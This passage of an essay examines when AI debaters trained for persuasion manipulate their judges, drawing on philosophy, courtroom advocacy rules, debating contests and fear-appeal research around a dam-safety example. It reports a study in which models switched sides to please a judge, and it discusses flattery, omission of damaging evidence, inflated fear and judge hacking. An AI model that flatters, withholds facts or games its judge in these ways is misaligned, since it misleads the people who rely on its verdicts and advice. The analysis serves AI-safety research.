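Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and concludes that a person can be manipulated by technology that has no intentions. Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with Othello's belief about Desdemona would still be wrong with it. Similarly, even if manipulating someone requires an intention and models have none, a model's flattery can still lead an official to vote the wrong way.

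At the other extreme, one could define manipulation purely by its effects, but then almost anything can manipulate. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), imagine Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it doesn't manipulate her. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that X's behaviour manipulates Y only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that kind of influence on Y, or on others like Y. The mud fails this condition because Jane's fear of cracks isn't why it looks like one. Joan's presents meet it, since she gives them partly because such presents make neglectful relatives feel guilty. Facebook's advertising algorithm also meets it, since it selects an advert partly because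 the user is likely to respond to it.

Reward training fits this condition closely. If praise before the verdict won votes, and the reward for those votes made praise more common, the effect of praise on judges helps explain why the model praises the official. But the same is true of a fair comparison with an earlier dam failure, if that comparison also won votes. The condition can't distinguish the praise from the comparison by itself, and Pepp and colleagues offer it only as an addition to some account of which influences are manipulative.

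Some positions fall in between. Pepp and colleagues consider saying that machines manipulate only in a loose sense, much as a thermometer "tells" us the temperature. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. Such loose talk may be useful if it gets people to ask who is responsible for the harm and how to prevent it, but it could also mislead them about how the machine works.

Klenk replaces the manipulator's intention with the system's function. A video recommender's function is to keep people watching, and its choice of the next video has nothing to do with showing them reasons to watch it. Another option is to count a system as manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. The two tests can give different results, because careful designers may still produce a system that is indifferent to showing people reasons.

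Klenk's article on carelessness goes further and suggests that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way, since most of them don't understand cause and effect, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. That no longer looks plausible for language models, which can find the flaw in an argument and explain it. But Klenk's test is whether an argument was chosen because it reveals reasons, and a model that can reveal reasons may still choose its arguments on other grounds.

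### Does the reward make every argument manipulative?

Someone who accepts Klenk's account could use it to argue against debate training as a whole:

1. Influence that is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons is manipulative.
2. A reward for persuasion makes a debater indifferent in this way.
3. So all of the debater's persuasion is manipulative, including its sound arguments.

The conclusion is hard to accept, and both premises have problems.

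To test the premise about indifference, suppose a cynic who would say anything to win happens to have a valid proof, and gives it to a judge who checks every step and believes the conclusion because of the proof. Has the cynic manipulated the judge? Klenk thinks people can manipulate with good arguments, as Gorin's politician did by defending the environment insincerely. *Interpersonal Manipulation* also discusses someone who can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. A proof always reveals reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what the sender would have done if it hadn't, and under the counterfactual test the sender doesn't manipulate him. Klenk considers this result wrong and adds a requirement that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons. But a written proof meets that requirement too, so the addition doesn't seem to help.

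The original result was arguably right. A card player who would have cheated with a bad hand is untrustworthy, but he has not cheated if he gets a good hand and plays it honestly. Likewise, the cynic's indifference is a reason to check the proof carefully, but once the judge has checked it, the indifference has had no effect on what the judge believes or why.

Klenk might not mind the disagreement, because on this account calling something manipulative isn't yet a criticism. Parents often manipulate small children, and Klenk thinks much of this is fine and that manipulation is wrong only where the setting calls for people to show each other reasons. But then the argument establishes less than it seems to. If "manipulative" is neutral, developers could accept that all of a debater's persuasion is manipulative and carry on as before. If the word is a criticism, as it usually is, indifference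 alone doesn't justify it, because the judge who checked the cynic's proof has nothing to complain about.

The neutral sense also wouldn't help developers choose among the moves in the dam debate. A trained debater may praise the official and make the fair comparison simply because each won votes. Its attitude is then the same in both cases, but only the comparison gives the official something relevant to check.

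The premise about the reward is partly a question of fact, because what training rewards also depends on the opponent's replies. The reward formula contains only the judge's votes or confidence, and nothing about reasons. But suppose that flattery and a sound correction would each win over two of eight votes, for a reward of 0.25. If the opponent then points out the flattery and those two votes move back, the flattery gets no reward, while the correction keeps its 0.25. After enough debates like this, the model might offer corrections because they give the judge a reason that still holds after the opponent replies. Such a debater isn't indifferent by Klenk's counterfactual test, because if a correction had revealed nothing, it would have lost, and the model would have learned to say something else.

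Klenk could reply that the debater still reveals reasons only to win. *Interpersonal Manipulation* allows that a manipulator may reveal reasons as a means, though never as a final end. If indifference means only having some other final end, a reward for persuasion may well produce it. But on that reading, the claim that all such influence is manipulative becomes much harder to believe, because it implies that a scientist who wrote a careful paper purely to get promoted would be manipulating every reader who found it convincing.

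It can also be difficult to tell whether a debater is indifferent. One model may have learned to give reasons that a judge can check, while another has learned to say whatever persuades the current judge. If checkable reasons are what persuade that judge, the two models would behave alike until something changed, such as a more gullible judge taking over or an opponent letting flattery pass.

So the conclusion about single arguments fails, because a sound argument doesn't become manipulative when a debater is rewarded for it. Any particular argument has to be assessed by what it gives the judge. A weaker conclusion about the training scheme still holds, which is that a reward that depends only on the verdict doesn't itself favour methods that reveal reasons. Any such preference has to come from the model's earlier training, or from opponents who expose tricks and judges who respond to the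 exposure. Developers aren't careless if they have good evidence that this works, but if they simply assume it, they are disregarding whether the winning methods reveal reasons, which comes close to Klenk's definition even if they mean no harm.

### Sincerity

Indifference and insincerity are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. An engineer who honestly believes a dam will fail might still shame an official into moving the residents. A cynic might offer a proof while privately doubting its conclusion.

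The political theorist Keith Dowding makes sincerity a condition of good persuasion. Dowding doesn't define manipulation directly, but describes how people would persuade each other in an ideal deliberative democracy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the conditions, persuaders may not appeal to reasons they don't accept or to emotions they don't share. AI debate with assigned sides seems bound to break the rule about reasons, since one debater may have to defend an answer it would reject. (Courts and debating contests permit something similar.)

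The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a debater can accept a reason without accepting the conclusion it supports. The debater assigned to argue that the residents should stay can sincerely point to the burden of moving 4,000 people while believing that they should move anyway. The factual question is harder for it. If the only evidence for a risk below 1 in 200 is an old survey that the debater considers worthless, any argument it makes from the survey breaks Dowding's rule.

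If a model has no emotions, the rule about emotions would forbid it from making any appeal to the official's fear, even one based on an accurate description of a flood and the correct risk figure, because the model doesn't share that fear. One could adapt the rule for machines by asking whether the emotion fits the facts, but then it would no longer be a rule about sincerity.

Debaters who choose their own answers, as in Irving and colleagues' original game, may still be insincere if they know something about the judge.

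### Arguing against measured beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested what models do with this freedom. They used 300 subjective questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its prior belief, so "belief" here means little more than a stable answer. They then dropped every question on which any model became inconsistent when they reworded it, which left 145.

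Next, they asked the models to choose a side to defend in front of a judge whose described outlook clashed with that belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, faced a judge described as vindictive. The models often switched to the side the judge would like. They rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The switching isn't very surprising, since the prompt told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, but it does mean that letting debaters choose a side doesn't guarantee that they'll argue sincerely.

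The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned outlook and was instructed to be objective. Each pair of models debated every question from both sides, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead implies winning about 64% of the time. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, o3 scored 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, GPT-4o scored −35.3 and Gemini scored −88.3. The gap between o3 and Gemini implies that o3 would win about 76% of their debates, and it won 80%. When the researchers rated each model separately for arguing with and against its prior belief, all four did better arguing with it. Consultants also won more often when they defended what they believed.

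The results for argument quality went the other way. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the side the model believed and one for the opposite side, without being told which was which. It chose the arguments against the model's belief more often for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It judged the argument for the believed side less attacking in about 54% of comparisons.

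Carro and colleagues take the persuasiveness result as support for the 2018 premise about refuting lies, but it is limited evidence for that premise. In simultaneous debates, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its judgments on average, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suspect that Haiku's prior beliefs played a large part, but they didn't measure those beliefs. One of the questions was whether a judge should take a bribe, and Haiku and the four debaters are unlikely to disagree much about that. If they mostly share opinions, the side a debater believed would tend to win even if believing it added nothing to the arguments.

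Shared opinions might also explain the quality ratings, since an unpopular side needs a clearer case and more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they are unsure whether this finding about people applies to models. Either way, GPT-5-chat gave higher ratings to arguments on the side that tended to lose. When the debaters took turns, Haiku also favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. A judge like this gives debaters only a weak incentive to find good reasons, and the reply to the indifference argument depends on that incentive being strong.

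## What courts and debating contests allow an advocate to do

Courts have depended on one-sided speakers for centuries, and debating contests give prizes to the best of them. Both have had to decide which kinds of persuasion to allow, and they have mostly done so by banning specific statements and conduct rather than by defining manipulation. Someone other than the speaker enforces these bans.

American trial lawyers have a lot of freedom, and the limits on them are mostly not about bad logic. In *Cassim v. Allstate* (2004), which Blumberg (2024) quotes, California's supreme court held that the other side can't complain if a lawyer's reasoning is faulty, because that is for the jury to consider. Indiana University's *Digest of Cases on the Propriety of Closing Arguments* lists many similar rulings. In New Jersey, a lawyer may ask jurors to draw inferences that are illogical "or even absurd".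 A Texas court allowed comparisons with fiction, Bible stories and jokes, and an Illinois court let a lawyer say that a doctor had handed out steroids like candy.

### Candour and evidence

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which states adopt with some changes. Rule 3.3 covers the duty of candour to the court. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, which follows the ABA's rule closely, bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offering evidence they know to be false. Because the rule requires knowledge, a lawyer who only reasonably believes that evidence is false may still offer it.

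Judge Niemeyer (1993), in *United States of America v. Shaffer Equipment Company*, describes a breach of this duty. The US Environmental Protection Agency had sued to recover more than $5 million it had spent cleaning up a contaminated site. Robert Caron, the official in charge of the cleanup, had claimed degrees he didn't have. When the other side asked about his credentials, a government lawyer objected that they were irrelevant. Two days later the lawyer researched the point and concluded that the credentials were relevant, but he didn't withdraw the objection. He then asked for judgment based on records compiled under Caron's direction, without mentioning that Caron was under investigation. The trial court dismissed the case. The appeals court agreed that the lawyers had breached their duty but thought dismissal too harsh. It also rejected the government's argument that only the exact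 wording of Rule 3.3 counted, and held that lawyers also have a general duty of candour.

Rule 3.3 treats law and facts differently. A lawyer has to tell the court about controlling precedent directly against the client, and ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* stresses that they must do so even when the other side has missed it. But the lawyer doesn't generally have to volunteer damaging facts. The comments on Nebraska's rule explain that the court expects the opposing party to present the other side.

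An advocate must disclose more when there is no opponent. In an *ex parte* proceeding, such as an emergency request for a restraining order, the judge hears only one party, so that party's lawyer must disclose every material fact the judge needs for an informed decision, including the unfavourable ones. In consultancy, the judge also hears only one side. If the same rule applied to AI systems, a consultant who knew about the inspection report on the dam would have to mention it, while a debater facing an opponent could leave it out.

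Even in an ordinary trial, the lawyer cannot always withhold evidence. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 3.4* (2019), lawyers may not unlawfully conceal documents, and before trial they must make a reasonable effort to comply with proper requests from the other side. The lawyer could leave the inspection report out of a speech but would have to hand it over if the opponent properly asked for it. The basic game that Irving and colleagues proposed has no step for requesting and handing over evidence.

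### Relevance, prejudice and fear

Rule 3.4(e) bars lawyers at trial from alluding to anything they don't reasonably believe is relevant, or that admissible evidence won't support. They also may not claim personal knowledge of disputed facts, unless they are testifying, or give a personal opinion on who deserves to win. The ban on personal opinions partly answers the worry about insincere advocates. If lawyers can't tell the jury what they believe, jurors have less reason to treat a speech as evidence of those beliefs.

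Thomas Zawada, an Arizona prosecutor, broke Rule 3.4(e) in a murder trial in 1994. The defendant pleaded insanity, and Zawada knew that all six mental health experts who had examined him had found him mentally ill. Without evidence, Zawada suggested that the defence had paid an expert $950 to invent a diagnosis. He also told the jurors to imagine hearing about a murder on the radio during a sunny afternoon with their families, and said they would then have to be able to tell themselves that they had been convinced this man was insane. Arizona's supreme court reversed the convictions, and the rule against double jeopardy prevented a second trial. Chief Justice Jones later suspended Zawada in *In the Matter of Thomas J. Zawada*. The speech about the sunny afternoon resembles the debater's claim that a decent official would be ashamed to hesitate, because in both cases the speaker tells listeners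 how bad they will feel if they vote the wrong way.

Federal Rule of Evidence 403, printed in the *2013 US Code* (2013), also allows a court to exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The drafters used "unfair prejudice" to mean a tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one. Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it damages one side's case, since all good evidence does that. Otherwise, as the treatise chapter *Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out, a confession would be the most prejudicial evidence of all.

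In *Old Chief v. U.S.* (Souter, 1997), prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with possessing a firearm after a felony conviction for an assault that caused serious injury. He offered to concede the conviction so that the jury wouldn't hear what it was for, and the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could. The details of the assault were relevant, but the concession proved the same element of the crime without tempting jurors to convict him for being a violent man. A similar test for the dam debate would be whether the debater could have made the same point in a less inflammatory way.

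Courts have an advantage in applying a test like this because the trial judge can often keep evidence from the jury. In AI debate, the same reader usually rules on the evidence and decides the debate, so an official who finds the flood account unfairly prejudicial has already read it.

### Asking jurors to imagine themselves as a party

American courts call it a "golden rule" argument when a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in a party's place. In *Caudle v. District of Columbia*, Judge Henderson (2013) ordered a new trial because of such arguments. Five police officers had sued their employer for retaliating against them after they complained about discrimination. In closing, their lawyer asked the jurors whether they would hesitate to speak up if their boss might call a meeting of the whole office about it. The trial judge upheld an objection, but the lawyer asked a similar question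 and then told the jurors to put themselves in the plaintiffs' shoes when setting damages. This time the judge told the jury to disregard the argument, and the jury awarded the officers $900,000 in total.

Henderson held that these arguments encourage jurors to give up their neutrality and decide from personal interest or emotion. The case was close, the remarks concerned central issues, and the appeals court didn't believe the trial judge's instruction had undone the harm. This is a reason to doubt that an AI debate judge could discount a manipulative passage after reading it.

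Every federal appeals court that has considered golden rule arguments rejects them on damages, but the courts disagree about liability, where at least four allow them. Craig Randall (2014), in a law review comment also titled *Caudle v. District of Columbia*, sides with those four. In one case he discusses, a driver suddenly found another car stopped or reversing on an interstate, and the driver's lawyer asked jurors to imagine themselves in that emergency. The jurors had to decide whether the driver had acted reasonably, and imagining the emergency could help them do that.

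The same distinction applies to the dam. Imagining your own children asleep in the valley could help with the practical question but not the factual one. Even on the practical question, a debater who asks the official to imagine only the flood leaves out the hardship to residents of having to leave their homes.

*Reptile* (2009), a manual for plaintiffs' lawyers by David Ball and Don Keenan, shows how advocates can adapt to a ban. It recommends presenting the defendant's conduct as a danger to the whole community. The FDCC (2017), an association of defence lawyers, objects that this still relies on jurors wanting to protect themselves and their families. The objection seems right, although the FDCC has an interest in making it. A ban on certain words lets advocates look for other words with the same effect, and a model in training would search for them over many thousands of debates.

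### German civil courts

German civil procedure depends less on the opponent. Section 138 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires parties to make their statements of fact truthfully and completely. Lawyers usually read "completely" as banning half-truths, not as requiring a party to make the other side's case. This is still stricter than the American rule. A party who described the dam's inspection history but left out the one bad report would probably violate Section 138.

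Under section 139, the judge must discuss the facts and the legal issues with the parties and ask questions where something is missing. The court also normally chooses the expert witnesses. John Langbein, an American legal historian, defended this arrangement in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). He argued that lawyers can still argue the law and the evidence for their side while judges take charge of gathering the facts.

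In the dam debate, this would mean that the official appoints an engineer to estimate the risk instead of choosing between two debaters' figures. This assumes that the official can find a competent, independent expert, but AI debate is meant to help with questions for which no such expert exists.

### Debating contests

Debating contests usually assign sides, so listeners don't take a speech as evidence of what the speaker believes. At the World Schools Debating Championships, judges mark each main speech out of 100, with 40 marks for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy. For content, judges assess the arguments as if they were written down, and should give a weak argument a low mark even if the other team never answers it.

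The manual of the World Universities Debating Championship tells judges to decide as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would. This imaginary voter is open-minded and well informed but not a specialist, and isn't taken in by sophistry. Under the National Speech and Debate Association's rules for American school contests, a debater who distorts evidence, for example by deleting "not" from a quotation, loses the round.

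Many judges in American policy debate (a format that relies heavily on quoted evidence) treat an argument, even a weak one, as conceded if the other team doesn't answer it. Speakers have responded by talking faster, some at well over 300 words a minute, so that their opponents run out of time to reply. This looks a lot like judge hacking, because the convention was a reasonable way to stop judges from inserting their own opinions, and competitors found they could win by exploiting it.

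A more basic reason not to copy the rubrics is that a debating contest measures skill, so a team that argues brilliantly for the wrong side deserves to win. An AI debate judge who reasoned this way would be useless. The 40 marks for style also reward good delivery whether or not it helps anyone understand the question.

### Strategic manoeuvring

The Dutch argumentation theorist Frans van Eemeren offers a more general account of where advocacy goes wrong. He and Rob Grootendorst described an ideal "critical discussion", in which two people follow ten rules to try to settle a disagreement on its merits. For example, each party must defend its position with relevant arguments and withdraw it if the defence fails. Neither may stop the other from raising doubts, falsely present something as agreed, or use confusing language.

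Real arguers also want to win. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser use the term "strategic manoeuvring" for trying to be effective while staying within these rules. An arguer can do this by choosing which points to raise, adapting them to the audience, and choosing how to present them. None of this is suspect in itself. The manoeuvring "derails" when the wish to win leads the arguer to break a rule, and the result is a fallacy.

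This suits AI debate quite well, because it allows for debaters who want to win and doesn't require anyone to find out what a model intends. A judge can check whether an argument is relevant to the question. But the account covers omissions less well, since none of the ten rules directly requires an arguer to volunteer contrary evidence. The rule about withdrawing a failed position also conflicts with the reward. In the constant-sum scheme that Kenton and colleagues used, a debater who honestly conceded would probably lose all eight votes and get nothing.

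### The dam debate under these rules

In the table, the official takes the place of a juror in an American court, a judge at a debating contest, or the audience of a critical discussion. Some entries are judgement calls because courts decide these matters in context.

| Move | American trial rules | Debating contests | Strategic manoeuvring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk figure with a vivid, accurate flood account | Allowed if evidence supports it, though a judge might cut graphic detail | Rewarded | Sound |
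| 2. Flood account alone, as a reason to think the risk is high | Improper, because it is irrelevant to the risk | Low marks for content, perhaps high marks for style | Derailed |
| 3. "99 chances in 100 that it holds" | Allowed | Allowed | Sound unless it confuses |
| 4. Leaving out the inspection report | Allowed, unless there is no opponent or the opponent properly asks for it | Allowed | No rule directly broken |
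| 5. Technical vocabulary that adds nothing | Usually allowed | Likely to lose marks | Derailed if it obscures the point |
| 6. "A decent official would be ashamed to hesitate" | Probably improper | Little credit for content | Derailed |
| 7. Praise just before the verdict | Irrelevant, but mild praise probably passes | Little credit | Derailed if it replaces an argument |
| 8. Fair comparison with an earlier failure | Allowed if it is in evidence or common knowledge | Rewarded | Sound |

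A case in the Indiana digest shows why the fair comparison needs its condition. A lawyer told jurors about a famous $29.6 million verdict that nobody had introduced into evidence, and the appeals court found that this had undermined the fairness of the trial. When a debater cites an outside case, the judge needs some way to check that it happened as described.

The American rules are strictest about the flood account on its own and the appeal to shame. They are lenient about the wording of the risk, the missing report and the jargon, although several of the philosophical definitions count at least some of these as manipulation. The leniency is deliberate, because courts expect an opposing lawyer to convert the figure, find the report and explain what a phreatic surface is. Using the same rules for AI debate means expecting the opposing debater to do this too.

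### The defence of partisan advocacy

The usual defence of one-sided advocates is that they mislead nobody, because everyone knows they are partial, the other side supplies what they leave out, and an impartial person decides.

In a 1958 report for the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools, Lon Fuller and John Randall argued that partisan advocates improve a judge's decisions. Someone who investigates a dispute alone tends to recognise a familiar pattern early, and then gives too much weight to whatever fits it. Two committed advocates keep the case open until the judge has seen it from both sides. But Fuller and Randall also held that advocates do their job badly when the desire to win leads them to distort the dispute.

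Their argument is that advocates can keep a judge from deciding too early, which requires a judge whom the advocates can influence. Some model judges may not meet this condition. In the experiment on debaters' beliefs by Carro and colleagues, the judge mostly chose the same side of a question whichever models were arguing.

The judge in AI debate knows that the debaters are partial. Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher, doubts that this knowledge excuses much. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), he argues that lawyers who repeatedly try to make people believe things the lawyers think are false can't escape the charge of deception by calling it advocacy. This may be too quick, since jurors don't take a closing speech as the lawyer's own testimony. But you can know that a speaker is partial without knowing which sentences to discount, or by how much. The official may expect some exaggeration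 and still not realise that "99 chances in 100" describes a risk above the threshold.

A debater's known partiality also doesn't protect people who later use the trained model without a debate and reasonably take it for an adviser. A model that learned to omit awkward facts because an opponent was there to raise them may keep omitting them when there is no opponent. American law would treat this as an *ex parte* (one-sided) proceeding and require full disclosure.

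David Luban, a philosopher of law, disputes the idea that the other side will fill the gaps an advocate leaves. In *The Adversary System Excuse* (1983) and *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), he points out that the opponent is also trying to win and has no particular interest in completing the record. Each side wants to obscure whatever hurts it, and there is no reason to assume that two distorted accounts add up to an accurate one. AI debate can avoid one problem with courts, where one side can often afford a much better lawyer, because developers can give both sides the same model and documents. However, two copies of a model may overlook the same things, and experiments are needed to find out how often opponents correct omissions.

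The premise about an impartial judge leaves out competence. An official can have no stake in the outcome and still be unable to follow the engineering. In court, the lawyers and jurors are all human, so the best lawyer's skill can exceed an ordinary juror's only so far. When California's supreme court left faulty reasoning to the jury, it assumed that jurors have a decent chance of noticing the faults. That assumption is much less safe if a debater can construct an error that no human expert would find in a week.

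Evenly matched debaters can't easily outclass each other, but both may still be far more skilled than the judge. This gap hardly matters when the argument depends on something the judge can check, such as whether a passport will arrive in time. But when the debaters make rival claims about water pressure inside the dam, the official may have to go by which debater sounds more convincing. The defence therefore also needs the premise that the judge can recognise the better case after hearing both. This premise is close to the 2018 claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, and the experience of courts can't establish it for differences in skill that no court has faced.

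Luban concludes that the adversary system has only a weak justification, which is that it probably works about as well as the alternatives and replacing it would be disruptive. He thinks this is enough to justify keeping the system, but not to excuse a lawyer for doing something that would otherwise be wrong. He makes an exception for criminal defence, where a zealous advocate protects an individual against the power of the state.

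Forcing a defence lawyer to reveal damaging facts might violate the defendant's rights. An AI debater has no client to protect, so it can be forced to reveal the inspection report without violating anyone's rights. A prosecutor is therefore a better model for it than a defence lawyer. In *In the Matter of Juan M Martinez*, Justice Lopez (2020) reprimanded a prosecutor for conduct that included asking jurors to imagine the defendant sitting on their chests and strangling them. Lopez wrote that a prosecutor's role is to seek justice and not convictions. Developers can't make a debater put justice ahead of winning just by instructing it to, because a debater rewarded only for the verdict still loses votes whenever it reveals a fact that helps the other side.

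## When an appeal to fear or pity is a good argument

American courts mostly decide case by case how far a lawyer may appeal to a jury's feelings. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, preferred a general rule. He praised the Areopagus, an Athenian court, for forbidding speakers to talk about things outside the case, and complained that the handbooks of his day taught little except how to put a judge into a particular mood. He wrote that arousing pity or anger has nothing to do with the facts, and that doing it to a judge is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it.

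In the next chapter, though, Aristotle lists emotion as one of three means of persuasion. Speakers can persuade through character, by seeming credible; through emotion, by putting the audience in a certain frame of mind; or through argument, by proving something or seeming to prove it. One early scholar explained the apparent contradiction by supposing that someone else wrote one of the chapters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* also gives a simpler explanation, from the philosopher Christof Rapp. Rapp thinks Aristotle was objecting to speakers who relied mainly on emotion and aroused it with ready-made formulas that didn't address the case.

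Aristotle's definition of anger fits this reading. He defines it roughly as a painful desire for revenge after an undeserved slight to you or people close to you. A speaker can therefore make a jury angry by showing that there was a slight and that it was undeserved. If those facts matter to the case, the speaker has aroused an emotion without leaving the subject.

Aristotle also thought that irrelevant appeals work better on jurors than on citizens in an assembly. The citizens are on their guard because they are deciding about their own interests, while jurors are deciding about other people's affairs and may give in to a speaker without really judging. An official who lives outside the valley is more like a juror, and so are most judges in AI debate.

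### Reasonable, weak and fallacious appeals

Logic textbooks have often treated appeals to fear and pity as inherently fallacious. In *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992), the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton examined 56 cases from advertising, politics, labour negotiations and ethics, and concluded that we should judge each appeal on its merits. Some appeals are reasonable, even if they aren't conclusive. Others are weak because they leave obvious questions unanswered. Calling an appeal fallacious is a more serious charge, and Walton thinks a critic has to support it with evidence from the text and its context.

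On this view, an emotional appeal is fallacious, roughly, if it is irrelevant or replaces evidence the speaker should have given. LibreTexts' *Illegitimate Appeals* explains that a speaker with a weak case might try this because people who are angry or anxious find it harder to stay focused on the real issues. Walton (2008), in *Appeals to emotion*, similarly describes such appeals as attempts to bypass the critical questions a listener would normally ask.

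Walton's *Scare Tactics* (2000), which Snoeck Henkemans (2001) reviewed, describes a fear appeal as an argument in which the speaker presents an outcome the audience fears and argues that they should take a particular action to avoid it. This is ordinary reasoning about consequences, and a listener can question it by asking whether there is another way to avoid the outcome or whether the action has bad side effects. A debater who urges the official to move 4,000 people, without considering whether engineers could lower the reservoir instead, has given a weak argument but not necessarily a fallacious one.

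For Walton, whether an argument is fallacious also depends on the kind of conversation people are having. An argument is fallacious if it misuses a technique in a way that seriously hinders the purpose of the conversation. In a 1995 review of Walton's earlier book, the philosopher John Deigh objects that a bad argument can serve that purpose well. For example, a negotiator might use a question-begging argument to talk a stubborn opponent out of a demand. The argument would still be fallacious even if both sides were happy with the deal.

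Deigh's objection applies to the dam debate, where the purpose is a correct verdict and the flood account can produce one on its own. Walton could reply that we should judge the technique over many debates, since the same account would be just as frightening if the dam were sound. But Deigh's approach reaches the same conclusion more directly, because the account is irrelevant to the risk whatever the verdict.

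### Fear that fits the danger

Fear fits a situation if there is a real danger and the fear is about as strong as the danger warrants, given how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. Noggle's norm that emotions should suit the situation relies on the same idea. Aristotle is less help, because the *Rhetoric* never discusses whether the emotions a speaker arouses are appropriate.

Deigh describes two ways an appeal can arouse the wrong emotion. When a defence lawyer argues against sending an ill client to prison, some sympathy is appropriate, since prison is harder on sick people. Exaggerating the illness to get more sympathy than it warrants produces what Deigh calls inflated emotion. If the lawyer talks instead about the hard lives of the client's ancestors, the sympathy is misplaced, because their lives have no bearing on the sentence. A debater would arouse misplaced pity by describing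 the workers who died while building the dam.

A debater can inflate fear without saying anything false, so checking each sentence for truth isn't enough. Ten accurate paragraphs about drowning and one accurate line about probability could leave the official as frightened as if the dam were about to collapse. Deigh traces inflated emotion to false premises, such as calling a manageable risk "a potential disaster", which is true of his examples but doesn't cover this case.

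### Three tests

These ideas suggest three tests for an emotional appeal:

- **Relevance:** Do the facts that arouse the emotion bear on the question the judge is answering?
- **Proportion:** Is the emotion about as strong as the evidence warrants?
- **Calm:** Would the judge still accept the conclusion after calming down, with the same facts in mind?

Whether an appeal to fear or pity passes the relevance test depends on the question. Walton (2014), in *A Dialectical Analysis of the Ad Baculum Fallacy*, reports Charles Kielkopf's complaint that textbooks fail to separate reasons for acting from reasons for thinking a claim true. In an example from Fallacy Files' *Emotional Appeal*, a student can't prove a theorem by telling the teacher how many hours the proof took, because the hours don't affect whether it is correct. But the teacher can reasonably mention a failing grade to get the student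 to work on the theorem.

The official's two questions differ in the same way. Fear can help the official appreciate a reason to move the residents, but it isn't evidence about the risk. So the flood account passes the relevance test when the debater also gives the figure of 1 in 100 to answer the factual question, but not when the debater offers the account alone as a reason to think the risk is high, even if the fear it causes is mild.

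An appeal to pity works in much the same way, and either side can make one. Suppose one resident is 85 and would have to leave the house she was born in. Her distress is a reason against moving people, so the debater who wants them to stay may fairly describe it, though it has no bearing on how safe the dam is.

Suppose a flood would kill a quarter of the residents, or 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths this winter is 10 if the risk is 1 in 100, 5 at the threshold of 1 in 200, and 0.1 at 1 in 10,000. A vivid account of the flood would be the same in all three cases, so the official can't learn from it how afraid to be, and the debater needs to give the probability too. Nobody can say exactly how much fear an expected 10 deaths warrants, so the proportion test will mostly catch clear exaggeration.

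The test should be done calmly because, as Aristotle observed, people judge differently when they are friendly than when they are hostile. An official might agree at midnight to move everyone and be unable to explain the decision the next morning. However, passing the test doesn't show that the argument was good. If the flood account convinces the official that the dam will probably fail, that belief may last for weeks after the fear has gone. The official must also keep the facts in mind during the test, since people can become calm by forgetting how bad a flood would be. If the judge is a model, developers could give a fresh copy the same facts in plain words and compare the verdicts, though plain wording can also mislead.

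"A decent official would be ashamed to hesitate" does badly on all three tests. It is irrelevant to the factual question, and a debater who uses it on the practical question before the debate has settled whether the residents should move is assuming the conclusion. An official would feel about as much shame at a risk of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 100, so the shame doesn't vary with the danger. An official who voted yes only to escape the shame would have no reason left to give for the vote once the feeling passed. The remark is also harmful because it makes hesitation shameful, and an official needs to hesitate to ask the questions that would expose a weak case.

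### What fear appeals do to an audience

Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified several defensive reactions to alarming messages, which *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises. People stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or deny that the threat matters. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, is an attempt to predict when people will act and when they will defend themselves in this way:

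1. People who receive the message judge the threat. They consider how severe it is and how susceptible they are to it. If it seems trivial or remote, they take little notice.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider what they can do. They ask whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If both answers are encouraging, they try to control the danger, usually by taking the action. If not, they try to control the fear instead, by denying the threat or rejecting the message.

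If the model is right, frightening the official could backfire. An official who believes the dam may fail but sees no way to house 4,000 people in winter might decide the engineers are exaggerating. A debater who wanted the official to agree would do better to include a workable plan.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 independent samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a fear appeal with those of people who saw a milder message or none. On average, the groups differed by 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the fear appeal would be more persuaded about 58% of the time.

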